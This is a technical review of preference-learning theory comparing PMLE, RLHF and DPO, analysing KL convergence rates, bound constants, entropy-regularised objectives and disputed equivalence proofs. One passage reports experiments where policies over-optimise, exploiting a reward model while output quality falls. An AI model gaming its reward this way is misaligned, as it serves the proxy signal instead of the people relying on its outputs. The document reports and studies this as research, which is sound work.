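The last step, from log-probabilities to KL divergence, determines the rate. Suppose the target policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each, and the fitted policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The log-ratios ln(π*/π̂) are −0.095 and 0.105. Forward KL is their average, 0.005. Their typical size, the root mean square, is 0.10, twenty times as large. The average is small because probabilities sum to one, so a policy that overstates one response's probability must understate another's, and the errors nearly cancel.

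*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) had already bounded forward KL for a broad family of preference losses, and Yun and colleagues borrow part of its proof. That proof bounds KL by the root mean square of the log-ratio, without using the cancellation. If the mean squared log-ratio shrinks as 1/n, the bound therefore shrinks only as 1/√n.

Yun and colleagues keep the cancellation by using an identity from a blog post, Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Write r for the ratio π̂(a|x)/π*(a|x). On responses drawn from the target, r averages exactly 1, so adding r − 1 inside the expectation changes nothing:

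KL(π* ‖ π̂) = E[−ln r] = E[r − 1 − ln r].

The quantity r − 1 − ln r is never negative, and near r = 1 it is about ½(ln r)². In the example, half the mean squared log-ratio is 0.005, which matches the KL. If r is bounded, the KL is at most a fixed multiple of the mean squared log-ratio, so the 1/n rate also holds for the KL.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the policy's loss on unlimited data exceeds the minimum by at most ε, and the leading terms in their theorem are proportional to √ε. They note that ε typically shrinks as 1/√n, in which case their bound on KL shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Yun and colleagues instead derive their guarantee for the policy from the recorded choices. At n = 10,000, the factors 1/n, 1/√n and n^(−1/4) are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the improvement is substantial if the constants are comparable.

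### Why 1/n is the ordinary rate

Maximum likelihood usually estimates a model's parameters with an error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times the data, as it does when averaging repeated measurements. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when two distributions are close, so a parameter error proportional to 1/√n gives a KL divergence proportional to 1/n.

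Schulman derives this quadratic behaviour, and the post's test case illustrates it. The KL between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is 0.005 when their means are 0 and 0.1, and 0.5 when their means are 0 and 1. Increasing the distance between the means tenfold therefore increases the KL a hundredfold.

The 1/n in the theorem means that PMLE learns a distribution about as efficiently as maximum likelihood learns anything else with a fixed number of parameters, so it is not evidence that preference data are unusually informative.

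Rates from different papers can look further apart than they are, because many analyses of RLHF and DPO bound the shortfall in expected reward rather than the KL. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). If the KL between two policies is at most 0.02, for example, those probabilities differ by at most ten percentage points. A KL of order 1/n therefore guarantees a reward shortfall of at most order 1/√n, the rate those papers usually report.

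### The size of the constant

The proof in the paper's appendix gives the constant that the theorem leaves out:

K = ψ · 16(2R²e^(4R) + 3) · e^(4γR), where ψ = (e^(4R) − 1 − 4R)/(4R)².

The factor e^(4γR) comes from inverting σ. Bounding KL by the squared log-ratio introduces ψ, since boundedness guarantees only that r is at most e^(4R). The middle factor arises because turning scores into a policy requires rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, and the proof bounds the error in that rescaling separately.

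For R = 1, γ = 0.5 and C_Π = 1, K/γ² is about 1.6 × 10⁵, or 6.6 × 10⁵ after correcting the use of Lemma 8. With the corrected value, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, reducing the bound to 0.1 would require 65 million preference pairs. R = 1 is also a very mild case, in which no response to a prompt is more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as any other.

In the running example, the corrected bound from the theorem is millions of times too large, so little of its size reflects the difficulty of the task. The target gives a, b and c with probabilities 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the sampling model picks each response a third of the time. The standard large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood then puts the expected forward KL at about 2.2/n, while the corrected bound, with the smallest R that allows this target, is about 1.7 × 10⁷ · ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

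A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, removes much of the excess. Let u be the fitted policy's error in the centred log-probability of a response. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gives

KL(π* ‖ π̂) = ln E[e^u] − E[u],

where both expectations run over the target's responses. The rescaling is already inside this formula, so it needs no bound of its own. Since u can differ from its average by at most 4R, the right-hand side is at most ψ · E[u²], and the constant becomes 32ψe^(4γR). The table compares the two versions for γ = 0.5 and C_Π = 1. Multiplying an entry by ln(|Π|/δ)/n gives the bound on forward KL.

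| R | Largest ratio allowed between two responses' probabilities | Published constant, corrected | Constant from the shorter argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.6 × 10⁵ | 2.9 × 10³ |
| 2 | 55 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10¹² |

For R = 1, the shorter argument reduces the 65 million pairs to about 290,000. For R = 5, it reduces the number of pairs by a factor of fifty billion, but the result is still too large to be useful.

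Yun and colleagues also show that a bound on forward KL implies one on reverse KL, but the reverse KL bound is larger by another exponential factor, (4R)e^(8R+1)/R² when R is at least ¼. At R = 1 this factor is about 32,000. So although both divergences provably go to zero, the guarantee for reverse KL is much weaker.

### Long responses make the bound vacuous

Boundedness sounds like a technicality, but for text it is the condition that does the damage. It puts the log-probabilities of all responses to a prompt inside a window of width 2R. The most probable response is then at most e^(2R) times as probable as the least probable one. The least probable of |A| responses has a probability of at most 1/|A|, so every response must satisfy

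π(a|x) ≤ e^(2R)/|A|.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Take responses of exactly 53 tokens, the maximum length in Yun and colleagues' summarisation experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000⁵³ such strings, or about e⁵⁷³. If any policy in the class gives a single response a probability of 1%, then

R ≥ ½ ln(0.01 × 50,000⁵³) ≈ 284.

With γ = 0.01, the value from those experiments, K/γ² is then about 10⁹⁹⁸. The shorter argument reduces it to about 10⁴⁹⁸. Even without any preference data, the assumptions imply that the KL between any two candidates is at most 4R, or about 1,138. A bound above 1,138 is therefore uninformative, and no conceivable dataset would bring the theorem's bound below that.

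A small γ doesn't help much. At R = 284 and γ = 0.01, the factor for inverting σ is e^(11.4), or roughly 90,000, but nearly all of the 998 digits come from the conversion from scores to probabilities, whose factors contain R but not γ. These factors are needed because the fitted policy might give high probability to strings that the target almost never produces. Such strings barely affect an average over the target's responses, however badly the policy misjudges them.

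These numbers would be smaller if the analysis excluded nonsensical responses. If it covered only 1,000 plausible responses to each prompt, with probabilities between one in a million and 1%, R would have to be at least half the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities, which is 4.6 instead of 284. The shorter argument then gives a constant of about 4 × 10¹¹ for γ = 0.5. This is still far too large for any dataset, but better mathematics could conceivably close a gap of that size.

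A language model gives every string some probability, but a theorem restricted to the plausible set describes only the distribution obtained by discarding all other responses and rescaling the remaining probabilities. It does not limit how often the model produces responses outside the set.

Measured values of the range are also large. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using several preference losses. One of these, a logistic loss with no reference model, is PMLE's loss with γ = 0.1 and no penalty. By the end of training, the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair differed by 73 nats on average. Both responses come from the dataset, so this figure does not include nonsense strings. A gap of 73 requires R to be at least 36, which makes the corrected constant about 10¹³⁶.

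The number of candidates raises a smaller problem. If we count every possible setting of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size of the smaller model in Yun and colleagues' summarisation experiments, at 16 bits per parameter, ln|Π| is about 3 × 10¹⁰. With a million preference pairs, even the limit on errors in preference probabilities, which has no exponential factor, would be about 120,000, although a mean squared error of probabilities can never exceed 1. This count is crude, because many settings produce almost the same policy and fine-tuning reaches few of them. Theorists can count only policies that differ appreciably, but nobody has shown that this number is small enough to give a useful limit for a model of this kind.

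### The analysed objective and the trained one

Yun and colleagues set β = 0 throughout their analysis, partly for simplicity and partly to show that preferences alone can identify the target. Their summarisation runs did include a small penalty.

A penalty with a fixed weight β changes the policy that the fit converges to. Suppose there are two responses, annotators prefer a to b 80% of the time, γ = 1, and the reference model gives each response half the time. With unlimited data, the fitted policy answers a with probability 0.8 if there is no penalty, but about 0.778 if β = 0.1. To reach the target, the developer has to reduce β as the data grow. In smooth problems like this one, the penalty shifts the policy by an amount proportional to β, which adds a KL divergence proportional to β². Keeping the 1/n rate therefore requires β to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

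The penalty could also help in a way the theorem does not capture. Yun and colleagues conjecture that starting from a well-aligned reference model would weaken the dependence on R, and leave this to future work. The conjecture seems reasonable because a policy that stays near a fluent model cannot put much probability on nonsense. But it would need a different proof, with assumptions about the reference model that the present theorem doesn't make.

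The requirement of an exact minimum is easier to relax, because the proof only requires a policy whose loss on the data is no higher than the target's. If training stops with a loss that exceeds the target's by ε, the same argument bounds the mean squared error in preference probabilities by 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n + 2ε. The exponential constant multiplies ε as well. In practice, nobody can check how far the loss is above the target's, because the target's loss is unknown.

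Getting close to the minimum can also make the model's outputs worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each policy's summaries with those of the starting model at regular intervals. With the logistic loss and no reference model, the summaries improved for about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed in quality. DPO followed the same pattern. The loss kept falling because the probability of the rejected responses fell faster than that of the chosen ones, although both became very improbable.

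The theorem's bound is far too loose to exclude such a collapse, so this result doesn't contradict it. But in this experiment the optimiser passed through the useful policy on its way to the minimum. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one can treat early stopping as a restriction on the class Π, but then realizability requires the target to lie in the smaller class, close to where training began.

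They found that training was more stable with the squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between a pair's log-probability gap and a fixed value. The average gap ended near 5 instead of 73, and summary quality held up. Their theoretical explanation is that the logistic loss flattens when the gap is large, so a small excess loss can correspond to a large error in the policy. At the end of training, they measured a curvature of about 0.0007 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. The drawback is that the squared loss corresponds to a model in which preference probabilities rise linearly with the score difference, which they consider less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.

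The reported summarisation win rates also describe a different policy from the one in the theorem. The theorem bounds the distance between π̂ and π*, but Yun and colleagues generated the PMLE and DPO summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the policy much more deterministic than π̂. This setting raises every token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 98–2.

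Their only experiment with a known target compares RLHF with their reverse-KL method and does not test PMLE. It uses ten prompts with ten possible responses each, and up to 65,536 preference pairs. The response probabilities are so nearly equal that R is only about 0.25. Even with R this small, and assuming C_Π = 1 and ln(|Π|/δ) = 10, the shorter argument would give an upper bound of 0.023 on PMLE's forward KL at the largest sample size. A policy that ignores the data and picks responses uniformly has a forward KL of about 0.005, already below that bound.

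### Linear rewards and noiseless preferences

Before anyone proved a rate for the policy, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had worked out the rate for the reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers that a language model computes just before its final layer. Maximum likelihood then estimates the weights with an error of order

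√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Squaring this gives (d + ln(1/δ))/n, the same form as in the PMLE theorem, with the number of features d in place of ln|Π|. The error is small only in directions that the data cover. If the two responses in every pair have the same value for a feature, the estimate of that feature's weight can be arbitrarily wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a good estimate can produce a bad policy. They construct cases in which always picking the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, however large n is. This happens because a response that appears rarely in the data can receive a high score by chance, and a policy that maximises the estimate will pick it. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score restores the 1/√n rate for the policy's reward. PMLE avoids this problem in theory because it reproduces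 a distribution instead of maximising estimated reward, and because its coverage condition applies to every candidate in the class.

Preferences can sometimes support a faster rate. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) considers a learner who sees pairs of samples from an unknown distribution, each with a label saying which sample is more probable. If the labels are always right, the parameter error can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

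In a normal distribution with an unknown mean, for example, the more probable of two samples is the one closer to the mean, so we can tell from each label which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After n pairs, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it, and that interval shrinks as 1/n. For a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 pairs, the interval is typically about 0.0035 wide, while the average of the same 2,000 samples has a standard error of 0.022.

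This speed depends on error-free labels. When Jourdan and colleagues let annotators choose according to the logistic function of the difference in log-probability, which is the PMLE link with γ = 1, the labels reduce the variance of the estimate, but the error still shrinks as 1/√n. The speed also depends on the shape of the distribution. If a distribution is normal with known spread, only its mean is unknown, and a series of rankings can determine it precisely. For an arbitrary distribution over three responses, error-free labels would give only the order of the probabilities, not their ratios. PMLE needs annotators to be inconsistent because it estimates those ratios from how often they contradict themselves.

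### Can one avoid the exponential cost of lopsided preferences?

Exponential dependence on the range of scores appears throughout the theory of preference learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the flat part of σ. When one response is far better than another, it wins almost every time, so the result gives little information about how good it is. They give questions with a single correct answer as a case where this matters.

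Estimating a large difference in quality takes far fewer comparisons if each one is between responses of similar quality. Suppose the true odds of a over z are a million to one. Estimating the log-odds directly with a standard error of 0.5 takes about four million comparisons, because z has to win a few times. Suppose instead that five intermediate responses divide the gap into six steps with odds of ten to one each. About 1,700 comparisons between neighbours in total then give the same precision, since the odds of the steps can be multiplied under the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the odds for direct comparison, but only with the square of their logarithm for the chain.

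Chen and colleagues build an algorithm on this principle. It collects new preferences during training by comparing the current policy's responses with those of a second model, which is periodically replaced with a better one so that the comparisons stay informative as the policy improves. The number of preferences it needs grows polynomially with the reward range. Earlier researchers had left open whether this was possible and suspected it might not be. PMLE with a fixed dataset cannot control which responses are compared. If the sampling model happens to produce responses at many levels of quality, the data contain the chain and the fit can benefit from it, but the worst-case bound does not account for this.

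Richer labels can also remove the exponential dependence. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add to each preference pair a rating of how much better the chosen response is. The rating measures the score difference directly, so the learner doesn't have to infer it from rare upsets. They cite a guarantee for standard DPO whose squared error contains e^(4R_max), where R_max is the largest reward, and prove that accurate ratings remove this factor. The exponential dependence does seem to affect all known methods that learn only from rankings in a fixed dataset. Viano and colleagues extend this claim to all known algorithms that learn only from rankings, which is too broad because Chen and colleagues' method uses rankings alone and avoids the dependence.

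Both remedies address the factor e^(4γR), which comes from inverting σ. In the PMLE bound for long responses, most of the excess comes from turning scores into probabilities, and better comparisons do not remove that part. A similar factor appears in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which studies learning with newly collected preferences and a KL penalty. The paper shows that the computationally demanding bonuses other algorithms use to encourage exploration are unnecessary. However, its bound on the total shortfall during training still contains e^(2η), where η is the inverse of the penalty's weight. For a weight of 0.1, that factor is about 500 million.

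## How is preference likelihood related to the RLHF objective?

RLHF, DPO and PMLE all learn Bradley–Terry scores from the same choices but convert them into response probabilities differently. RLHF and DPO multiply the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, while PMLE uses the scores alone. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) distinguishes the target distribution of an alignment method from the way the method approximates it. In these terms, RLHF and DPO approximate the same target in different ways, while PMLE has a different target.

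### From the RLHF objective to DPO

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π₀). Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

−β E[ln(π(a|x) / (π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β)))],

where the expectation is over responses from π. The denominator need not sum to one over all responses, so let Z(x) be its sum and define

π_β(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x).

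The objective then becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation and credit the formula to earlier work. The derivation also shows that RLHF already minimises a reverse KL divergence, with π_β as the target.

In the running example, the scores of a, b and c are ln 8, ln 2 and 0. Suppose the reference model gives these responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reverse of the annotators' ranking. With β = 1, we multiply these probabilities by 8, 2 and 1 to get 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2, gives the RLHF optimum (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). With β = 2, the multipliers are the square roots of 8, 2 and 1, and the optimum is (0.22, 0.32, 0.46).

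For any pair of responses, the optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the annotators' preference odds. For example, if the reference model produces a and b at odds of 1 to 3, annotators prefer a to b at odds of 4 to 1, and β = 1, then the optimal policy produces a and b at odds of 4 to 3.

For a language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

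r(x,a) = β ln[π_β(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(β ln[π_β(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β ln[π_β(b|x)/π₀(b|x)]).

The reward no longer appears, and the only unknown left is π_β. Replacing π_β with a candidate policy π and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss.

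At the optimum for β = 1, the implicit rewards of a, b and c are ln 4, 0 and −ln 2. Each is the original score minus ln 2, so the differences are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any set of rewards, once shifted by a suitable constant for each prompt, equals β ln(π/π₀) for exactly one policy π. DPO therefore doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express.

One of the derivation's three assumptions is that the policy class contains every distribution over responses. If it does not, π_β may lie outside the class, and RLHF and DPO can then produce different policies.

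Another is that π₀ gives every response a positive probability. If the reference model never gives a response, the RLHF optimum never gives it either, however high its reward. A language model normally gives every string some probability, but that probability can be tiny. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses for each prompt and compared their probabilities under a reference model based on Llama-2-7B. The model often put nearly all of a pair's combined probability on one response, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. If the reference odds are a million to one and β = 1, a 4-to-1 preference for the less likely response only reduces them to 250,000 to one.

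The last assumption is that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, no reward reproduces the choices, so there is none to find with the formula.

### PMLE as DPO with a uniform reference model

Suppose that the reference model gives every response up to some maximum length the same probability. Then π₀ cancels from the DPO loss, which becomes

−ln σ(β ln[π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)]).

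This is the PMLE loss with β in place of γ. With a uniform π₀, the closed-form optimum is likewise proportional to exp(r/β), which is the PMLE target for γ = β. In the example, PMLE with γ = 1 gives (0.73, 0.18, 0.09).

This policy and the two DPO optima all have a loss of 0.551 on the eight recorded choices, each under its own formula. We therefore can't determine from the choices whether to include the reference model, just as we can't determine the value of γ from them.

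The two losses differ at the start of training. DPO starts with π = π₀, so every implicit reward is zero, every predicted preference is 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. PMLE computes preferences from the reference model's probabilities. With γ = 1, it initially predicts that a beats b only a quarter of the time and that b beats c a third of the time, for a loss of 1.05.

The DPO and PMLE losses both raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If the reference model gives a probability of 0.75 to b being preferred over a, PMLE starts with a weight of 0.75 for a choice of a over b and 0.25 for a choice of b over a. PMLE therefore makes its largest initial updates where the annotators contradict the reference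 model's ranking.

A uniform reference model also gives the RLHF penalty a simpler meaning. The *entropy* of a policy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a|x) ln π(a|x),

measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, 0.76 for the PMLE policy in the example, and ln 3, or 1.10, for a uniform choice among the three responses. For a uniform π₀, KL(π ‖ π₀) is a constant minus H(π). Penalising distance from the reference model is then the same as rewarding entropy, which is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

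Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, apply the steps of the DPO derivation to this objective and arrive at the PMLE likelihood. They aim to explain SimPO, a popular training method with no reference model. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin. They describe both additions as practical fixes that do not follow from the derivation, so the derivation supports only the plain PMLE loss.

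### The reverse-KL objective and its entropy term

PMLE fits the policy directly to the choices. In *Beyond RLHF*, Yun and colleagues also derive a method that keeps the same target but trains the policy by reinforcement learning. It starts from the reverse KL divergence to the target:

KL(π ‖ π*) = −E[ln π*(a|x)] − H(π),

where the expectation is again over responses from π. Nobody knows π*, but under the PMLE assumption γ ln π*(a|x) equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt. We can therefore fit a reward model r̂ with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and substitute r̂/γ for ln π*. The unknown constant does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying by −γ turns the problem into maximising

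E[r̂(x,a)] + γ H(π).

With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the objective becomes

E[r̂(x,a)] + γ H(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the RLHF objective plus an entropy term of weight γ. Its optimum follows from the same algebra as before. The entropy and the penalty together contribute −(β + γ) ln π + β ln π₀ inside the expectation, so the optimum is proportional to

π₀(a|x)^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(r̂(x,a)/(β+γ)).

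The exponent on π₀ is below one, which flattens the reference model and gives more weight to responses it rarely produces. As β falls to zero, the reference model's influence vanishes and the optimum approaches exp(r̂/γ), the PMLE target. The table shows this effect in the running example, with γ = 1 and the correct rewards.

| β | RLHF and DPO: a, b, c | Reverse KL: a, b, c |
| --- | --- | --- |
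| 2 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.46 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.49, 0.28, 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.21, 0.12 |
| Approaching 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 |

At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum gives b or c only about three times in a million.

Xiao and colleagues had reached the same entropy term a year earlier by a different route, which they call *preference matching*. They did not assume that people's choices reveal an ideal model. They asked what should be added to the reward so that the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to e^r. For responses numbered by i, the problem is to find a function R such that maximising

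Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i))

always has that solution. At the maximum, the derivative r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the total. The desired solution also has r_i = ln π_i plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives a differential equation,

R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + constant,

whose solutions are R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. When we average over the policy's responses, the terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount for every policy. What remains is the entropy, with a weight of exactly one. This is the reverse-KL objective with γ = 1 and β = 0.

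The result holds in both directions, so no other bonus that depends only on a response's probability has this property. The ordinary KL penalty has it only if the reference model is uniform and β = 1. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF passes on the reference model's biases even when the reward model is perfect, and that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not help. In the example, people prefer b to c two times in three and the rewards are exactly right, but at β = 1 the policy still gives b and c equally often.

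### Does RLHF miss the target?

Yun and colleagues argue that if β stays fixed as data accumulate, RLHF keeps the policy tied to the reference model, so it can't reach π*. If β instead shrinks to zero, as a regulariser's weight normally does with more data, they argue that the policy becomes deterministic. The table shows both problems, and no row in its RLHF column matches the target (0.73, 0.18, 0.09).

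The miss can be very small, though. With β at about 0.55, the RLHF optimum in the example has a forward KL of only about 0.0004. A well-chosen β nearly makes up for a reference model that ranks the responses in reverse order, although adjusting β alone could not usually compensate this well with many responses.

The dilemma also has exceptions. With the correct reward, the RLHF optimum is proportional to π₀ · (π*)^(γ/β). This equals π* if the reference model is uniform and β = γ, or if π* is proportional to π₀^(β/(β−γ)). For example, when β = 2γ, RLHF reaches the target if and only if π* is proportional to π₀². Annotators then favour the responses that the reference model already gives most often, and training only has to sharpen that model's distribution.

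Yun and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with the earlier ten-prompt simulation. They set γ = 0.5 and drew the target and the reference model independently, using random scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then trained policies on between 32 and 65,536 preference pairs and picked the best β for each method at each sample size. As the number of pairs grew, forward KL fell towards zero for the reverse-KL method but levelled off above zero for RLHF.

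With unlimited data, the RLHF policy's log-probabilities equal the reference model's plus γ/β times the target's, up to a constant. The reference model is unrelated to the target here, so it acts as noise, and the best choice on average is β = γ. The remaining error then comes from the reference model's random scores, so RLHF should level off at a forward KL of about 0.005, no better than a uniform policy that ignores the data.

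So the plateau results from the choice of reference model. Yun and colleagues say they wanted the target and the reference model to be close, but they are close only because both are nearly uniform. A real reference model already contains much of what a good assistant needs, such as grammar and facts. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show how much RLHF loses in practice. The reverse-KL method also had the advantage of using the true γ.

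### Does the reverse-KL result justify RLHF?

Yun and colleagues present their convergence theorem for the reverse-KL method as a justification for RLHF, up to a minor correction. They note that the two objectives coincide when γ = 0, and that RLHF can be viewed as minimising a reverse KL in the limit as γ goes to zero.

The theorem justifies the objective with a positive entropy weight, but letting γ go to zero gives little support for removing the entropy term. If we hold people's preferences fixed as γ shrinks, the target exp(r/γ) puts all its probability on the best response. If we hold the target fixed instead, the preferences approach coin flips, which carry no information about the target. The theorem's error bound also contains 1/γ², so it becomes infinite in the limit.

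RLHF also has a reverse-KL interpretation that does not require taking a limit, since its optimum π_β is a well-defined target for any β > 0. For a fixed β, the policy converges to π_β if the estimated reward converges to the true one, up to a constant for each prompt. RLHF is therefore inconsistent only if the PMLE assumption defines the target. If people instead judge how far a response improves on the reference model, so that their choices follow the DPO formula, RLHF and DPO converge to the right policy but PMLE does not.

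In the example, the two objectives have similar errors when the other's target is correct. If the PMLE target is correct, RLHF with β = 1 has a forward KL of 0.24 regardless of how much data it has. If the RLHF target is correct, PMLE with γ = 1 has a forward KL of 0.27.

Yun and colleagues anticipate part of this reply by calling it a tautology to show that RLHF converges to the solution of its own objective. The objection is reasonable, since such a result gives no reason to want π_β. It is also strange for the ideal model to depend on whichever model the developer started from. But PMLE likewise converges to the target that its own assumption defines. One argument for π_β is that the reference model contains information that the comparisons lack, and the formula combines the two much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence.

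The disagreement depends largely on what β is for. Rafailov and colleagues use the KL penalty both to guard against errors in the reward model and to preserve variety. As the reward model improves, less caution is needed, which is a reason to shrink β, but the need for variety remains. RLHF uses one setting for both purposes, which is why neither a fixed β nor a shrinking one seems right. The reverse-KL objective has separate settings, β for caution and γ for variety. This separation is a better argument for the entropy term than the claim that the term vindicates RLHF.

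It also implies that entropy can't replace the KL penalty while the reward model is unreliable, and experiments support this. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They divided the bonus by response length because longer summaries would otherwise earn a larger bonus. At a learning rate at which ordinary RLHF worked well, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models over-optimised whatever the weight of the bonus, exploiting the reward model while their summaries got worse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at learning rates ten and twenty times lower.

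The smallest model did improve at a lower learning rate, but it performed about as well without an entropy bonus. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong and fall in the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be chance. The overall pattern still makes sense, since a policy can increase its entropy by spreading probability over poor text that the reward model scores too highly.

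Yun and colleagues kept the KL penalty when they tested the entropy term on real summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against human-written summaries was 73% with the term and 72% without it. The larger model's win rate was 84% with the term and 82% without it. The standard deviations over three runs were about one point, so the effect is small at best.

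### Do DPO and RLHF always share an optimum?

The derivation of DPO suggests that it has the same optimum as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute this. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one, for every pair in the data. For a pair in which people prefer a to b, this requires

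ln[π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x)] > −(r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β.

The condition fails when the reference model makes b so much more likely than a that the reward can't reverse their order. In the example with β = 2, it fails for all three pairs. People prefer a to b by 4 to 1, but the RLHF optimum produces b more often than a.

According to Yang and colleagues, RLHF then produces a policy that favours b, whereas DPO keeps raising the odds of a over b without limit. They argue that the DPO loss on a recorded choice always falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. To prove the claim, they take the RLHF optimum, move some probability from b to a, and calculate that the DPO loss falls.

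This calculation leaves out the people who choose b. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose b over a one time in five, and those choices also enter the loss. Suppose we move enough probability to raise the predicted preference for a from 0.80 to 0.89. The loss falls from 0.223 to 0.118 when annotators choose a, but rises from 1.609 to 2.197 when they choose b. The average loss, weighted four to one toward choices of a, rises from 0.500 to 0.534.

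In general, let z be the difference between the two implicit rewards and p the true probability that people prefer a. The average loss for the pair is

−p ln σ(z) − (1 − p) ln σ(−z).

The derivative of the expected negative log-likelihood with respect to z is σ(z) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(z) = p, which is when z equals the true difference in rewards. The model's odds of a over b then exactly match those of the RLHF optimum. This holds for any reference model that gives both responses a positive probability.

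Another problem is that the proof never uses the condition it is about. The calculated fall in the loss would be the same if the reference model favoured a. If the step were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF never share an optimum, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, and that they need the condition only for the equivalence of the objectives.

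*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the same conference, correctly reaches the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues. Shi, Song and colleagues include both possible outcomes of each comparison in the loss for unlimited data. They prove that RLHF and DPO achieve the same optimal value when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. The result holds however the reference model ranks the responses.

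If the data contain only choices of a over b, which is common when annotators judge each pair once, the DPO loss can push the odds of a over b up without limit. This happens whether or not the disputed condition holds. A reward model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would have the same problem, because such data put no upper limit on how much better a is. The problem comes from finite data, not from the reference model's ranking.

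Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck at policies that improve on the reference model but still favour the dispreferred response, because its gradients become too weak. In the example with β = 2, the RLHF optimum is itself one of these policies, since it raises the odds of a over b from 1:3 to 2:3. When the loss includes both outcomes, the average gradient is zero at that point because the policy is already optimal.

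Their warning is still partly right, because the optimum that RLHF and DPO share can favour a response that most people reject, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Suppose a reference model answers the question about South Africa's president with "Jacob Zuma" 95% of the time and "Cyril Ramaphosa" 5% of the time, while nine in ten annotators prefer Ramaphosa. The shared optimum gives the correct answer, Ramaphosa, 32% of the time with β = 1, 81% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1. PMLE with γ = 1 gives it 90% of the time, regardless of the reference model.

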